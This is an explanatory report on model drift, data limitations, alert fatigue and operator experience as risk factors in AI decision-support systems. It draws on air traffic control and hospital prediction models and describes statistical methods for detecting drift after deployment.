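# Model drift, data limitations, alert fatigue and controller experience as risk factors in deployed AI decision-support systems

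## The four risk factors and the people who assess them

An AI decision-support system is software that predicts, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspected bleeding on head scans for a radiologist to check. Air traffic services use them to forecast aircraft positions and to warn when two aircraft may come too close. A system can pass its tests and then become less safe in service, or it may never have been as safe as its tests suggested.

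This report covers four risk factors in deployed AI decision-support systems. Model drift is a change in a model's performance over time, usually because the data it now receives differ from the data its developers built it on. A data limitation is a gap or fault in the data that was already present on the first day of use, such as a set of traffic records with hardly any thunderstorms in it. Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts because earlier alerts were too frequent or unhelpful. The fourth factor is the experience of the people who work with the system, since someone with too little experience, or the wrong kind, may not notice when the system is wrong. All four appear together in a 2026 account of air traffic control, where these people are the controllers.

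### Decision support in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers guide aircraft from take-off to landing. Each team is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries, and hands each aircraft over to the next team as it leaves. Their main duty is separation, which between airports usually means keeping aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They also have to keep traffic moving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a scheduling problem controllers must solve while the aircraft are flying, because they can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to gain time.

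A trajectory prediction estimates an aircraft's position and altitude at each moment over the coming minutes. The software computes it from the aircraft's position and speed, its flight plan, its known performance and the wind. Without it, controllers have to work out in their heads where each aircraft will be.

A conflict alert is a warning that two aircraft are about to come closer than the separation limit. The simplest version assumes that both will hold their present speed and heading. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v is its relative velocity, they will be closest after a time t = −(r · v) / |v|², at a distance of |r + vt|. The system raises an alert if that distance is below the limit, the altitudes are also too close, and the aircraft would cross the limit within a set look-ahead time, often about two minutes. For example, two aircraft at the same altitude,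 30 nautical miles apart and flying head-on at 450 knots each, close at 15 miles a minute. They would cross a five-mile limit in 100 seconds, so the system raises an alert. If one of the pilots already has an instruction to turn in half a minute, the straight-line assumption is wrong, and so is the alert. Working systems add refinements that reduce these false alerts but don't eliminate them. The April 7 version of a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes a section on a task force to find improvements to the controllers' conflict alert system.

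Other software works much further ahead. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs US air traffic control, began using a system named SMART. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works beside the agency's existing systems. SMART uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and limits on airspace, predicts traffic flows, and updates its recommendations as the day's conditions change. The fact sheet also says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", but the word has a different meaning here than in "conflict alert". These are largely scheduling conflicts, in which more flights are due in a piece of airspace than it can take. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, used the word in the same sense in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the agency's June press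 release on the contract, when he spoke of thousands of scheduling conflicts that end up as delays. Controllers are still responsible for handling two aircraft that are about to pass too close to each other.

On September 21 the FAA started limited use of SMART around the three main airports of the Washington area and required staff to review every recommendation, as Ryan reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). Only seven weeks later, on November 10, it announced an expansion to all 22 air route traffic control centers, which handle aircraft between airports. According to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data, which come from about 200 sources, and send scheduling recommendations to a national command center in Virginia. The command center forwards them to the facilities concerned,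 where local managers decide whether to act.

By then, according to the FAA, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is between three and four flights a day. The averages measure efficiency, not how often SMART's forecasts are wrong or how often managers reject its recommendations. On October 9, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked for a pause until the FAA answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight, including what a planned 90-day evaluation would cover. The November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. It came 50 days after the launch, so a 90-day evaluation that began on launch day would not have finished.

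SMART is further removed from the aircraft than a conflict alert is, so it could do harm less directly. A controller can dismiss a bad conflict alert. A bad SMART forecast would leave the same controller, hours later, with more traffic in her sector than anyone had planned for, and she might have no way of knowing that software had contributed. Someone else therefore has to watch for bad forecasts.

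### Who watches, and at what level

The list of risk factors comes from an attempt to identify who should assess them. In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a general framework as the seminar's main product. Gaube and colleagues published the detailed version in March 2026, with appendices that apply it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

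The framework has two layers. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people who use the system and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has matching parts, which are the job of overseeing, any tools for it, the oversight personnel, and the organisation that gives them time and authority. Oversight therefore extends beyond the AI system to problems such as a rota that puts too few people on a night shift.

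Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three levels:

| Level | What people watch | Who does it in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, as they appear | Controllers and their supervisors |
| Systemic | Patterns over many cases, often in weekly or monthly reviews | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, AI developers |
| Compliance | Whether the organisation meets regulations and its own rules | Compliance officers, auditors |

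One person can hold several of these roles. A controller is a user of a conflict alert system, and she also oversees it each time she accepts or overrides its output.

People at every level go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. An invented example shows how the levels connect. Suppose airlines change the way their aircraft descend, and a trajectory predictor begins to place descending aircraft a little too high. A controller gets a conflict alert that does not fit what she sees on the radar, judges it implausible and overrides it within seconds. Weeks later, a safety engineer reviews the logs of accepted and rejected outputs and finds that the rejections cluster on descents. He judges how serious the pattern is, and the developers retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues write that in most organisations the changed system must then often run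 in simulation for several weeks without an incident before it goes into service. An auditor can later check whether all this took place and order further changes if it did not.

Monitoring is the step most likely to fail without anyone noticing. Gaube and colleagues treat it as signal detection, the problem of telling meaningful signs from meaningless ones. They say it succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. In the invented case, the engineer found the pattern because somebody had arranged to log rejected outputs. He could not have found it if the system had stored only the alerts. To intervene, overseers need the authority and skill to act, and a workable action must exist.

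The air traffic control appendix lists six risk factors in one sentence, where it describes systemic overseers assessing risk. Besides model drift, data limitations, alert fatigue and controller experience, the list includes unsuitable interface design and controller training. An organisation chooses its interfaces and training directly, and can use either to remedy the other four. Drift and fatigue build up during operation without anybody choosing them, faulty data come with the model, and experience depends on who is on shift.

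It makes sense to place the four risk factors at the systemic level, because a controller at her screen can hardly tell whether a single wrong prediction or useless alert is part of a trend. She is also badly placed to judge her own fatigue or the limits of her experience.

The appendix provides no method for rating the six items. Gaube and colleagues say that severity should be mainly about safety, balanced against traffic flow, but they give no scale, threshold or measure for any item. They leave users of their blank template to define their own risk assessment process. The appendix therefore identifies alert fatigue as a problem but gives a supervisor who suspects it no way to decide whether it is bad enough to justify changing the alerts.

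The list also rests on expert judgement. The four applications are worked examples on paper, and the authors offer no incident data to show that these six items matter more than others. The words "such as" also show that the list is not meant to be complete. The insulin appendix has a shorter version that includes drift, interface design and alert fatigue but omits data limitations and experience, even though insulin pump users can be inexperienced. The list is best read as a sensible set of places to look for risks.

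### Hazard, harm and risk

Gaube and colleagues call the items on the list "risks", but safety work needs finer distinctions. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as two aircraft converging without anyone having noticed. Harm is injury, death or damage. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is over a stated exposure, such as a million flights. Risk combines likelihood and severity, and organisations do this in several ways, from simple multiplication to coloured grids. A risk factor is a condition that raises the likelihood or the severity. Drift is a risk factor because it makes a hazard more likely to go unnoticed, though it does not cause injury by itself.

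A little arithmetic shows where each factor enters. Let m be the share of real conflicts for which the system gives no alert, u the chance that a controller overlooks a conflict when there is no alert, and n the chance that she fails to respond in time to a true alert. The chance that a conflict gets past both the system and the controller is then

m × u + (1 − m) × n.

With invented values of 5% for m, 20% for u and 1% for n, the result is just under 2%. If drift doubles m to 10%, the result rises to 2.9%. Data limitations also affect m, but from the first day. If the controllers on shift are less experienced and u doubles to 40%, the result is again about 3%. If alert fatigue raises n from 1% to 5%, the result is nearly 6%. This increase is the largest because the system in this example catches most conflicts, so most of the protection depends on people answering the alerts. Other values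 could rank the factors differently. The formula also treats the three quantities as independent, which they seldom are. For example, a controller who has come to rely on the alerts may well look less carefully when none sounds.

### The four outcomes of an alert

The quantity m is one of the standard measures of an alert system, all of which are calculated from a two-by-two table of whether a conflict is coming and whether the system gives an alert.

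| | Conflict coming | No conflict coming |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alert |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

Designers can reduce misses by increasing the distance at which the alert sounds, but this causes more false alerts. Because real conflicts are rare, even a good system can produce mostly false alerts.

The table is hard to fill in from real records. A controller who receives a true alert normally turns one of the aircraft, which prevents the conflict. In a log of outcomes, that alert looks like a false one, because in both cases an alert sounded and the aircraft passed safely. To tell them apart, an analyst has to work out what would have happened if nobody had acted.

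### Fixed rules and learned models

Most conflict alerts that researchers have studied follow fixed rules like the one above, with formulas and thresholds that engineers chose, and are not AI in the current sense. In a learned model, developers fit the parameters to past data instead of writing the rule themselves. Evidence from the older alerts therefore only partly applies to learned ones.

Findings from rule-based systems carry over best to learned ones on the human side. Controllers respond to how often alerts come and how often they are worth the interruption, and there is little reason to expect a false alert to be less tiring because a neural network produced it. The findings on alert fatigue should therefore hold, at least roughly.

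Findings on experience are less safe to transfer from fixed rules to learned models. A controller who has worked with a fixed rule for years knows its weaknesses, such as that it always sounds an alert for an aircraft that is about to level off. A learned model's errors may not follow a pattern that anyone can describe, and they may change each time the developers retrain it, so her knowledge can go out of date without her noticing.

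The older alerts are least informative about drift. Changing conditions can affect a fixed rule too. If traffic grows denser, the same thresholds will produce more alerts, but engineers can read the rule and work out why. With a learned model, they often have only the change in performance to go on. Hospital records provide better direct evidence of how learned models decline in service.

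## How changed conditions degrade a model

Developers usually freeze a learned model's parameters before it goes into service. Traffic, patients, procedures and computer systems then keep changing, so the model's old test results gradually stop reflecting how well it works. The effect on performance and the remedy both depend on what has changed.

X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. For a model that forecasts late arrivals, X might be the airline, route, weather and time of day, and Y whether the flight arrives late. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y) how often each outcome occurs. For a yes-or-no event, P(Y) gives the base rate. The model is meant to estimate P(Y given X), the probability of the outcome for a case with particular inputs.

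Distribution shift is a systematic change in any of these. A small sample can look unusual by chance, so *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* counts a difference between two datasets as a shift only if sampling variability did not cause it.

### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the distribution of outcomes for a given input, P(Y given X), stays the same. The model receives the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Engineers often call this data drift, the term used in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), which draws on interviews with practitioners.

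European air traffic is going through such a change. The *Seven Year Forecast 2026-2032* (2026) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, assumes that demand on certain flows will drop sharply in the short term because of the crisis in the Middle East and the Gulf. It also takes the airspace restrictions of 2025 as its baseline, since nobody can predict when those areas will fully reopen. A trajectory predictor built on traffic from before the restrictions would now receive more flights on detours and fewer on direct routes, even if every aircraft still climbed and descended as it used to.

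An invented example shows the effect on errors. Suppose a trajectory tool is badly wrong for 2% of routine flights and for 12% of flights that are avoiding bad weather. While 95% of flights are routine, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%.

In a stormy season, a quarter of flights have to avoid weather, and the rate becomes

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 12% = 4.5%.

The errors have nearly doubled, although the tool is as accurate on each kind of flight as it was before. Retraining it on more of the old traffic would do little to reduce them. It needs more examples of flights around storms, and until it has them, supervisors could tell controllers to trust it less on stormy days.

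An average can also hide a decline. Suppose the mix stays at 95 to 5, but an update lowers the error rate on routine flights from 2% to 1.6% and raises it on weather flights from 12% to 20%. The overall rate is still about 2.5%. Because routine flights make up 95% of the total, a slight improvement there offsets a large deterioration on weather flights, where controllers probably most need help.

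Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied whether model drift affects groups of patients differently, using data from 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They built models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Its calibration got worse for men but held steady for women. The team also tested automatically adjusting each model whenever its overall calibration got worse. For pneumonia, this improved accuracy in both racial groups but did not close the gap between them. The study shows how such gaps develop, but not that they harmed patients, because nobody used the models in treatment.

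The best-known hospital case of a change in patient mix is from spring 2020. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

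Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain why a larger share of them set off alerts, but not why the total went up, because sending healthier people home adds no alerts. The hospitals must also have had more patients whose readings triggered the model, and COVID-19 is the obvious reason. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so nobody can tell from their figures how many of the extra alerts were false. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses reported getting too many.

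### Prior shift

Prior shift is a change in the base rate of an event, P(Y), while cases with the event look as they did before, and so do cases without it, so P(X given Y) stays the same. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) points out that the proportion of delayed flights varies from one period to another, so flight delays may behave like this for a time. In a hospital, influenza becomes rarer among coughing patients each spring, though a patient who has it looks much the same as in winter.

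When an event becomes rarer, it becomes less probable for every combination of inputs, so P(Y given X) changes as well. But it changes by an amount that anyone can calculate from the old and new base rates. Suppose developers built a model on data in which 10% of patients caught an infection, and the rate has since halved to 5%. The model gives a patient a risk of 20%. The correction uses odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

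corrected odds = predicted odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

The predicted odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 to 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, so they are now 0.474 times their earlier value. The corrected odds are therefore 0.25 × 0.474 = 0.118, and the corrected risk is 0.118 / 1.118, or about 10.6%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20 used to catch the infection and 80 did not. Infections are now half as common, so the 20 become 10. Patients without an infection are slightly more common (95% instead of 90%), so the 80 become about 84. That makes 10 infections among about 94 patients, or about 11%. Halving the prediction comes close here but fails at high risks, where a predicted 90% should become 81%, not 45%.

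The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it never changes which of two patients is at higher risk. A model can therefore rank patients as well as before even when its calibration fails. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the infection example, the AUROC is the same before and after the rate halves. A hospital that uses the model to choose which ten patients to see first is unaffected, but one that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% will now treat some patients whose real risk is below 8%.

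Something very similar happened in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US veterans. Its Care Assessment Needs algorithm estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The VHA uses the scores to manage care for high-risk veterans and measure its quality. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a version that the VHA built on 2016 records and put into service in January 2019. They applied its original formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans, scoring each veteran once each December from 2016 to 2020, and checked the outcomes the following March. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, as several VHA operations do.

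Between the first and last years, the base rate of hospitalization or death fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among veterans the model rated high-risk, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which Kolla and colleagues estimate added 18,288 false positives. The AUROC stayed stable, but for veterans with the highest predicted risks, the predictions no longer matched the outcomes.

The 21% fall in the rate of events accounts for nearly all of the lost precision. The algorithm always flags a tenth of veterans, and in both years it caught about 48% of those who were hospitalized or died. If it catches the same share of events while events become 21% rarer, its precision must also fall by 21%, from 18.3% to about 14.5%. Kolla and colleagues also found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including telehealth use, office visits and laboratory results. But when they rebuilt the algorithm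 without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift, it drifted just as much.

Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. The base rate dropped most, from 3.9% to 3.1%, between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just reaching American hospitals. Over the following year, the rate fell only slightly further. Something else had probably lowered it too. The researchers mention general possibilities, such as better data or new diagnostic criteria, but don't settle on one.

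The lost precision also distorted a quality measure. The VHA tracks the share of its high-risk veterans who see a palliative care team, which treats the symptoms of serious illness. That share barely changed between the 2018 and 2020 scores, from 2.9% to 2.8%, but false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who had such a visit. A manager who watched only the overall share would have missed this increase.

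### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X) that a change in the base rate of Y does not explain. The same inputs now lead to a different outcome. More traffic is not concept drift if it still causes delays in the same way.

In air traffic, concept drift can occur on known dates because authorities change the airspace on a fixed schedule. A EUROCONTROL monitoring report (2026) covers the improvements in the cycle from 22 January to 18 February. After such a change, a flight between the same two cities may have to take another route. *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction* describes route-prediction models trained on past flights, with a separate model for each origin-destination pair. They outperformed an earlier model but did not account for changes in route availability. They could not predict a route that was missing from the training data, and some of their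 predictions were incompatible with the airspace structure.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) give a hospital example in *Mind the Performance Gap*. In a pandemic, staff change how they use gowns and gloves, which may affect how infections spread on the wards. A patient could then have a different risk of infection than a patient with the same record had a year earlier.

Knowing the new base rate is not enough to correct for concept drift, so developers usually retrain the model on recent data. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* reports that, on data with frequent drift, retraining produced better models than training once. However, an engineer interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* recalled that early in the COVID-19 pandemic her team knew the data had changed but did not yet have enough new data to train on. Concept drift can also make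 some inputs useless, so a model retrained on the same inputs may still perform badly.

### Changes in software and data feeds

A model's inputs can also change when the flights or patients they describe have not. A software update might switch altitudes from feet to metres, deliver a blood test result a day late or leave a field empty. The model may keep producing predictions from the faulty data without showing an error message. The fault can look like any of the three shifts, but the remedy is to repair the data feed, because retraining would fit the model to the faulty data.

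Running the unchanged model on a correct record of the same cases shows whether the live data feed or changed conditions made it less accurate. If its performance recovers, the feed caused the drop. Ötles and colleagues did this with a model that predicted which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. From July 2020 to June 2021 the model ran every day on live data, but the staff never saw its scores. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records. The team then extracted the same patients' data again from the research database they had used to build the model, and the AUROC was 0.783. The passing year had therefore not worsened the model's ranking of patients, but the live feed had lowered the AUROC by 0.016.

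These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the study also found that a problem in the admissions data feed had stopped the model from running on 10 of 356 days. The live score differed greatly from the reconstructed one for 46 hospital stays, and 41 of these included many days on which the model had not run.

Ötles and colleagues got a different result for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the patient was infected and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The score worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and the passing year accounted for almost all of that. This change is not very informative about calibration in practice, however, because the model's risk scores had never been usable as probabilities. Only 0.6% of patients caught the infection in the first year, and a model that predicted 0.6% for everyone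 would have had a Brier score of about 0.006.

NASA faces the same danger with a set of models that predict airport runways, taxi times and arrival times from live feeds. In *Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, Coupe, Amblard and colleagues warn that the models will perform worse if live data is processed differently from the training data. To prevent this, they store each model in one object with the code that prepares its inputs, so that the same code runs in training and in service.

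Some models take other models' predictions as inputs, so mistakes can also pass from one model to another. Coupe and colleagues therefore score predictions separately according to whether the inputs were correct. In one sample from Dallas/Fort Worth airport, the runway model was right for 58 of 66 flights with correct inputs (88%) and for 22 of 27 flights with at least one wrong input (81%). The sample is too small to prove a difference, but over time engineers could use such a record to decide whether to look for the problem in the model or in its inputs.

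### Four hospital systems after deployment

The Michigan study covered one model that nobody was using for care. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) covers four systems in everyday clinical use at a large healthcare organisation, each followed for 18 to 24 months. System A warns of deterioration in ward patients, system B warns of sepsis, system C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D estimates the risk of a bad outcome from scans. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study.

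Kopanitsa used the AUROC to measure ranking and the calibration slope as one measure of calibration. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. The table shows each measure at validation before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
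| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, outcome from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened within six months while the ranking barely changed, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have found the problem late. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently fails first, but system D does not fit this well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance.

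The study also found that calibration was worse in all four systems when more inputs were missing, and in three of them when data arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had almost no connection with calibration. In systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These findings suggest that much of the decline came from how people recorded data and when it reached the model. This evidence is weaker than the Michigan comparison, because monthly figures for four systems provide fewer than a hundred data points, and two things that both get worse over time can be correlated without one causing the other.

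Some of the apparent decline may have occurred because the systems worked. Before deployment, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% received ordinary care. Afterwards, staff could see the score and treat the patient early. If early treatment prevents the deterioration, the 40% looks too high in the records, just as a true conflict alert looks false after the controller has turned one of the aircraft. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem, and the study cannot separate this effect from real decline. It also excluded any system that developers had retrained or adjusted during the period, so its figures describe models without maintenance.

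### Whether models always decay

A popular statistic comes from the title of a Towards Data Science article, *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*. The article is a monitoring company's summary of other people's research, so it is a weak source for such a sweeping claim. It also includes two models that stayed accurate throughout, and it says that a shift in the data does not necessarily make a model worse.

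The studies of decline provide better evidence of stability. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the VHA algorithm from 2016 to 2018. The Michigan model, trained on records from 2013 to 2017, ranked patients as well in 2020–21 as in 2019–20 when it received its data in the original form, even though a pandemic had begun in between. System C's AUROC fell by only 0.02. None of these is a perfect example of a stable model in service, because the VHA had not yet deployed its algorithm in those years, the Michigan hospital never acted on its model's scores, and system C did lose some calibration.

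In all these cases, the conditions relevant to the model changed little. From 2016 to 2018, the VHA algorithm's inputs did not shift notably, and its base rate stayed between 3.8% and 3.9%. System C worked mainly from laboratory results and structured records in outpatient clinics, and late data was not clearly linked to its calibration. Systems A and B, which declined more, relied on readings and notes that busy staff had to enter within hours.

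Time alone is a poor guide to how much a model has degraded. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers took a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 without it than it had on the earlier patients. That is a modest loss for nearly a decade, whereas Systems A and B lost much of their calibration in under two years.

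In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) simulated traffic lights at a road junction to test how performance changes as traffic differs more from the training conditions. They fitted a learned program and a rule-based one to each of 20 traffic patterns, then ran every version on all 20. Cars took longer the more a pattern differed from the one the program was fitted to. Taschin and Tonguz suggest that learned programs degrade more sharply than rule-based ones. Their main evidence is that the learned program's results tracked the size of the difference more closely, which does not by itself mean that its performance fell further.

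Nobody knows how common stable models are. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months and that calibration commonly worsened over one to three years. Its main counterexample, a study with stable calibration slopes, followed patients for about three years rather than monitoring a model in service for that long.

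The studies here include no long record of a deployed air traffic model like the records from the VHA or Kopanitsa's four systems. Engineers know when scheduled airspace changes will take effect, so they can anticipate some of the drift and test a route or trajectory model on the new structure beforehand, but they get no such notice of a war or a run of storms.

Planners can also allow for wrong forecasts. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, studied ground delay programs, which hold flights at their departure airports when the destination can't take them. They used a learned model to forecast how many flights each airport could handle, then compared two ways of planning the delays. One treated the forecast probabilities as correct, and the other allowed for errors in them. When the researchers shifted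 the airports' real capacity away from the forecast, the second plan performed up to 15.6% better than the first.

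## Detecting drift when true outcomes are late or missing

The hospital studies measured drift from complete records, often years later. Staff who run a live system must detect a decline while outcomes are still coming in, and some outcomes never reach them in a usable form. Few organisations seem prepared for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

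Staff can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs, or its performance against known outcomes. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but only outcomes show directly whether the predictions are right.

### Monitoring inputs

An input monitor compares recent data with a reference set, usually the data the developers built the model on. The analyst picks an input, such as flight length, and sorts both sets of flights into the same bins. The figures here are invented:

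| Flight length | Reference | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 miles | 50% | 30% |
| 500 to 1,000 miles | 30% | 30% |
| Over 1,000 miles | 20% | 40% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the reference set, 50% of flights were under 500 miles and 80% were under 1,000. This month the figures are 30% and 60%. Both gaps are 20 points, so the distance is 0.20.

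The population stability index (PSI) takes the change in each bin's share, multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio of new share to old, and adds up the results:

(0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) + 0 + (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24.

Many companies set the alarm at 0.2, so this month's traffic would trigger it.

Neither number shows whether the predictions have got worse, and no fixed distance separates harmless shifts from dangerous ones. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts hospitalisation. In mid-2023 the monitor detected a real shift in the results of one blood test (*A global log for medical AI*, 2025). In a simulation of the next 18 months, the shift moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients. By contrast, *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring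 Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (Tonguz and Taschin, 2025) found that a KS distance of just 0.02 could raise travel times at a simulated road junction by about half.

Input monitors can also miss concept drift. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulation from a survey of mental health among technology workers. Their model predicted who had sought treatment, and relied heavily on whether people said their mental health interfered with their work. They gradually weakened the link between interference and treatment, as if people with the same difficulties had become less willing to seek help. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but KS tests on the most important inputs found no significant change because people's answers had not changed. A second measure raised some intermittent alarms, but these were unrelated to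 how far the link had weakened.

### Monitoring outputs

An output monitor tracks the alert rate, the average predicted risk, or both. It needs only the system's own log and is largely unaffected by shifts in inputs that the model hardly uses. Within days, it can reveal a change such as the 43% rise in sepsis alerts in spring 2020.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto combines this with input monitoring. Every night, software compares the past month's inputs and predictions with those from development. It also tracks how many values are missing or out of range, which helps expose a broken data feed.

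Monitoring a model's outputs also can't detect pure concept drift. A frozen model gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so if the inputs haven't changed, the predictions won't change either, even if they have become wrong. A fixed quota hides even changes in the predictions, because the model always flags the same share of cases. This happened at the VHA, where the share of veterans flagged stayed at a tenth while precision fell.

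Comparing sites can help staff locate the cause of a shift. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each hospital that uses a shared model, with a severity score based on how many monitors detect drift. If predictions shift at only one hospital, its data feed is a sensible place to look first.

### Monitoring performance

A performance monitor compares predictions with actual outcomes. To check calibration, staff can compare the sum of the predicted risks with the number of events. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 8%, the model predicts 80 events. If 50 occur, its predictions are 60% too high on average.

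Small increases in error are hard to see in daily figures, so some monitors add them up over time. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total of the difference between each day's errors and an allowed level, and the total cannot fall below zero. Suppose a trajectory tool usually makes five bad predictions a day and staff allow seven. If it makes 6, 9, 10 and 8 on four successive days, the total goes to 0, 2, 5 and 6. If the chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5, it does so on the fourth day, although eight errors in one day would hardly have attracted attention.

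The limit is difficult to choose. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three limits on clinical risk models with artificial drift, and found that stricter limits reduced false alarms but led to longer delays and more missed drifts. At the middle limit, the chart detected 40 of 48 drifts, but the results depended heavily on the random seed. Each of the three seeds was used for 16 runs. All 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight misses came from another. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default limit. A hospital has to decide how many false alarms it can accept, then calibrate the chart on its own data.

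### Late outcomes and outcomes that people change

Staff know within minutes whether two aircraft have lost separation, but they must wait 90 days to check a patient's predicted risk of dying within 90 days. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured the effect of such delays in simulated data. A monitor needed 1,300 cases to detect drift when outcomes were immediate, 2,300 when each outcome arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when it arrived 2,000 cases late. By the same reasoning, a monitor that needs a month of outcomes to detect a fault in a 90-day risk model will raise its alarm about four months after the fault began. Using whatever outcomes have arrived so far would be misleading, because a death is recorded at once but a patient counts as a survivor only after 90 days.

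Waiting for outcomes does not help when somebody has acted on the prediction, because a conflict that a controller prevents looks like a false alert in the records. A conflict probe is a tool that predicts conflicts, in some versions up to 20 minutes ahead. *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe*, by Paglione, Oaks and Ryan, explains that the probe deletes its alert once it has the redirected aircraft's new flight path. If 60 of 100 alerts are true and controllers resolve 58 of those conflicts, the records show only two losses of separation. The apparent precision is 2%, and would be 0% if controllers had resolved all 60, but the real figure is 60%.

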